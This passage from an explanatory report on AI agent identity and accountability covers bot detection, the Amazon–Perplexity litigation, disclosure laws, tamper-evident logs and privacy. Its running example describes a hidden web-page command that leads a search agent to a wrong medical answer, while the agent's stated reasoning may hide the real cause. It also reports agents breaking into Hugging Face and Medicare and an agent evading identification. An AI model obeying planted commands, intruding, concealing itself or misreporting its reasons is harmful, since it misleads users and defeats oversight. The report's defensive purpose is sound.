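| 0.5% | 45 | about 100 | 69% |
| 2% | 180 | 98 | 35% |
| 12% | 1,080 | 88 | 8% |

To keep people below 5% of the flags in the middle row, the detector could wrongly flag only about one person in a thousand.

This problem remains even when some agents sign their requests. If three-quarters of the agents in the middle row began signing, the website could set them aside, and the remaining visitors would resemble those in the top row. The detector would still flag about 98 people but catch only 45 agents. So as honest agents start to identify themselves, blocking everyone the detector flags turns away more people for each bot it stops. An extra check, such as asking the visitor to confirm an email address, does less harm to a person than a block.

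Correctly flagging a visitor as a bot also doesn't reveal who owns it. A website can run popular agents itself and record what their visits look like, which may be enough to recognise Muse. Those records won't help identify a program that somebody wrote last week to copy medical journals.

### Amazon and Perplexity

The best-known dispute over an undeclared agent concerns Comet, Perplexity's web browser, whose assistant can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it didn't authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately evading identification and so interfering with Amazon's efforts to manage security risks.

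Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person and of refusing to stop. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop for the time being.

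The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, cancelled that order on 4 August. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the judges considered the assistant "a tool, not a person" under the hacking law. On the facts before them, they concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. They limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in that law, left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

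The court attributed the visit to the customer. When an agent shops through a customer's account, Amazon can identify the customer but can't tell that software is operating the account, which it also wanted to know. The journal database's log has the same gap if the search agent uses the manager's own token. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman asks whether, after the ruling, Amazon could bring claims against the users themselves.

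On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, which Constantin describes as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December the judge had trimmed the complaint but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). The case has therefore not yet settled whether an agent has to identify itself to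 a website.

Better signing technology wouldn't have prevented the dispute, because Perplexity had a reason not to identify its agent: Amazon would have blocked it. Amazon also wants agents identified for reasons beyond security, and has complained that they bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes that each website publish a file listing what agents may do there, and suggests that many agents would probably comply, as major search crawlers do with robots.txt. This seems likely where the file permits something useful, but operators have much less reason to identify their agents to a website that blocks them all.

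The journal database is in a better position than Amazon, since the drug-safety team pays for access and the search agent benefits from proving that it works for the team. But strict rules can also drive away legitimate agents. Otsuka and colleagues' survey of agent identity describes employees whose useful agents lack company credentials. When the company's systems block these agents, the employees move them to channels with no logging.

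### People who post as agents

On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, people could post as agents, so a reader who came across an alarming post about what agents wanted couldn't tell whether a language model or a person had written it. Knowing who owns the account doesn't show which of them wrote the post.

Ordinary credentials can't stop people from posting as agents. An agent's owner normally controls its key, so the owner can type a post and send it with valid credentials. A proof of execution would be stronger evidence, but it would still be valid if the owner had instructed the model to repeat a given sentence. A reader would have to see the instructions to learn whose idea the post was.

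### Legal duties to disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be told when they are using an AI system and that AI-generated content carry machine-readable marks. It takes effect in August 2026, according to Otsuka and colleagues. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments in force from 27 July moved the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but Article 50 still applies.

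Article 50 aims to protect people who might mistake a machine for a human or a generated picture for a photograph. It would apply if the search agent chatted with a librarian at the journal. It doesn't clearly require the agent to identify itself as AI when it downloads an article from the journal's server, because no person is involved in the exchange. Marking the "no" as AI-generated also wouldn't tell the drug-safety team anything new, since the team already knew that AI had produced it.

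China's labelling rules, in effect since September 2025, come closer to identifying the source because they require both a visible label and metadata that attributes content to the system that produced it. The United States has no federal law on AI identity, although California requires machine-readable disclosure of AI-generated content. Japan's 2025 AI law imposes no binding duties. Singapore's cybersecurity agency advises organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents and authenticate them with short-lived tokens. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent can meet the EU's requirements and still break China's.

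### What a useful log contains

When an agent has made a serious mistake, an investigator wants to know what the agent received, what it did and which version was running. For the "no" about liver damage, a useful log would contain the following.

| Entry | In the example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The question and the exact text of everything the agent read | Whether a page contained a planted command |
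| Version | Hashes of the model, instructions and memory | Whether the tested agent gave this answer |
| Credential | The key or token used, and which copy used it | Which of a thousand copies to examine |
| Delegation | The grants from the team to the orchestrator and onwards | Who permitted each step |
| Tool calls | Each search and download, with its result | Whether the agent got the report or only the abstract |
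| Output | The "no", with its time, signature and recipient | What the team actually received |

The log should include the text of the documents, not just their addresses, because web pages change. An investigator who opens an address in December may not find the hidden command that was on the page in June.

Few agents let their users see this much. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents show detailed traces of their actions and reasoning, and another six summarise the reasoning without detailed records of tool use. Twelve offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a limit. Their operators may keep fuller records privately, but operators' own oversight also seems patchy. In an industry survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern their agents but were actively monitoring or securing only 47.1%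 of them on average.

Records of a single task are often scattered. Under MCP, the common standard for connecting agents to tools, each tool may keep its own log, with nothing linking its entries to the request that started the work. The problem is worse when several companies are involved. If the search agent uses a document agent to read the report, the vendor, the document agent's company and the journal database each hold part of the record. Otsuka and colleagues found no widely adopted standard for matching such logs, and in the same survey only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into communication between agents.

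The drug-safety team could have its orchestrator generate a random number for each task and require every agent to record it and pass it on. An investigator could then gather all the entries for the liver question. If even one subcontractor dropped the number, the trail would break, so both the team's contracts and the vendor's would have to include the requirement.

### How a hash chain exposes later edits

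The vendor keeps most of the records about its own agent, and after a costly mistake it has a reason to change them. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Let *e*₁, *e*₂, … be the entries in the log and *H* a cryptographic hash function. The vendor starts from a fixed value *h*₀ and calculates

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *H*(*e*ᵢ)),

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Each value depends on its own entry and, through *h*ᵢ₋₁, on all the entries before it.

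Suppose entry 412 records that the search agent downloaded only the abstract, and the log has 1,000 entries by the end of the day. The vendor sends *h*₁₀₀₀ to the drug-safety team that evening. A month later, after a complaint, the vendor changes entry 412 to "full report". The new entry has a different hash, so *h*₄₁₂ and every value after it change. When the team recalculates the chain from the entries it receives, the last value doesn't match the one it kept.

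The team needs its own copy of *h*₁₀₀₀. If only the vendor had held the chain, it could have altered entry 412 and instantly recalculated the 589 values from there to the end, leaving the chain consistent. For the same reason, the team can't detect an edit that the vendor makes before sending the evening's value, so sending a value every few minutes is safer than sending one a day.

A dishonest vendor could also keep two chains and show one to the team and the other to a regulator. The team and the regulator can expose this by comparing the signed values they received, as with the signed orders in the generals' problem.

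A hash chain can't reveal an entry that was false when the vendor wrote it or an event the vendor never recorded. Evidence of either has to come from someone else's log. For example, if the vendor's log records a download of the full report but the journal database's log doesn't, at least one of the logs is wrong.

Chains can also record changes to a model. Otsuka and colleagues describe AuditableLLM, a system that adds an entry for every round of further training and every operation to make the model forget data. Each entry refers to the one before. A vendor's customers could later use an independent copy of the latest hash to check the history of the model they had relied on.

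### Why a complete log may not explain an answer

Even a complete, unaltered log can leave it unclear why an agent gave an answer. Suppose the log records that the search agent opened the trial report, including the table of liver enzymes, then opened a web page with a hidden command to answer "no", and then answered "no". The agent may have followed the command, or it may have misread the table and would have given the same answer without the web page.

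The log can also include any reasoning the agent wrote out, but that reasoning is more text from the same model. The agent may write that the enzyme levels were normal even if the hidden command was the real cause. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that no current technology can verify an agent's intent. Secure hardware runs whatever code it holds and an audit trail records the agent's actions, but neither can establish what the agent intended.

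An investigator can often learn more from an experiment. The vendor could run the same version of the agent 50 times on the recorded inputs and 50 times on the same inputs without the hidden command. If the agent answered "no" in 46 of the first set and 4 of the second, the command would almost certainly be the main cause of the error. If the figures were 46 and 45, the agent probably can't read the table. The vendor can run this test only if it has kept the old model, instructions and memory as well as the log, and can't run it once an outside provider has withdrawn the model. The test also shows only what usually causes the error, not what happened inside the one run that misled the physician.

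Many mistakes can be found without going that far. If a record shows that the agent received only the abstract, its work was seriously flawed, whatever its reasoning was. The limit that Otsuka and colleagues describe matters most when the log shows nothing unusual but the agent still reached a wrong conclusion.

### Delays in finding out

Investigators may need the records long after the event. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. In another case involving OpenAI's agents, Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June, and the Australian government received a report about it on 10 September, 84 days later.

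The first delay is the time it took to attribute an intrusion. The second runs to the day the government was told, so part of it may have passed after the cause was known. Both matter when deciding how long to keep logs. A journal database that deleted its records after 30 days would have had nothing to compare with a report that arrived after 84 days.

### NIST's project

In a February 2026 concept paper from NIST, the US standards institute, Booth and colleagues treat logging as one of the problems NIST's project should work on. They ask how organisations can make agents log "their actions and intent" in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, how to ensure non-repudiation, which means that a party can't later deny an action, and how to trace each action back to a human's authorization. A log can preserve the intent an agent stated, but it can't establish that the statement was accurate.

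Other questions in the paper are just as basic. They include:

- which facts about an agent belong in its identity, and whether that identity should last or change with each task
- how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys
- how to give an agent the fewest permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do
- whether a user may see a result that an agent has assembled from several sources, when the combination is more sensitive than its parts
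- how to limit the damage after a prompt injection has succeeded.

The project would also track where prompts and data came from. It excludes retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and gives them to a model to answer from, so it might not cover a simple version of the vendor's search agent.

Comments on the concept paper closed on 2 April 2026. NIST intends to produce a practice guide with example systems, which it will build in its laboratories from commercial products. It has since published ten principles for agent identity, but *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement for a conference session on 10 November, still calls the demonstration project "planned". Nine months after the concept paper, which drew more than 600 responses, organisations still have no tested design from NIST to copy.

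### Traceability and privacy

The records that make an agent traceable also reveal a lot about the people it works for. If the drug-safety team's agents ask 40 questions in a week about liver damage from one drug, the vendor can guess that the team is worried about that drug. That information could move a share price, and in the example the drug's manufacturer is also a client of the vendor.

Otsuka and colleagues describe a general conflict between auditing and privacy. A useful investigation has to link events across agents and over time, but privacy requires that nobody can link them. Zero-knowledge proofs help only partly. An agent could use one to prove to the journal database that it has a valid subscription without revealing which subscriber it works for, but the database would still see when the request came and what it was for. Over thousands of requests, these details can reveal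 what an organisation's agents are doing. Otsuka and colleagues find no current framework that provides both useful audit logs and meaningful privacy.

The conflict is easier to manage between companies that have a contract. The vendor and the database company can each keep records under the random task number and combine them only after a complaint. The hash chain also allows selective disclosure, because it is built from the entries' hashes. To prove that entry 412 is genuine, the vendor can show that entry in full and give only the hashes of the other 999. It should add a random string to each entry before hashing it, or somebody could guess a short entry such as "no" and check the guess against its hash.

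On the open web, privacy and accountability depend on whom an agent's signature identifies. If each person's agent has its own lasting key, every website it visits can recognise it, and websites that share records can track that person across sites. ChatGPT Agent's signature confirms only that a request came from OpenAI's service, so a website with a complaint has to take it to OpenAI, which can look for the user in its records. This keeps the user's name from the website, but it gives OpenAI a record of every visit, and the website can't find the person responsible unless OpenAI has kept that record and agrees to search it.
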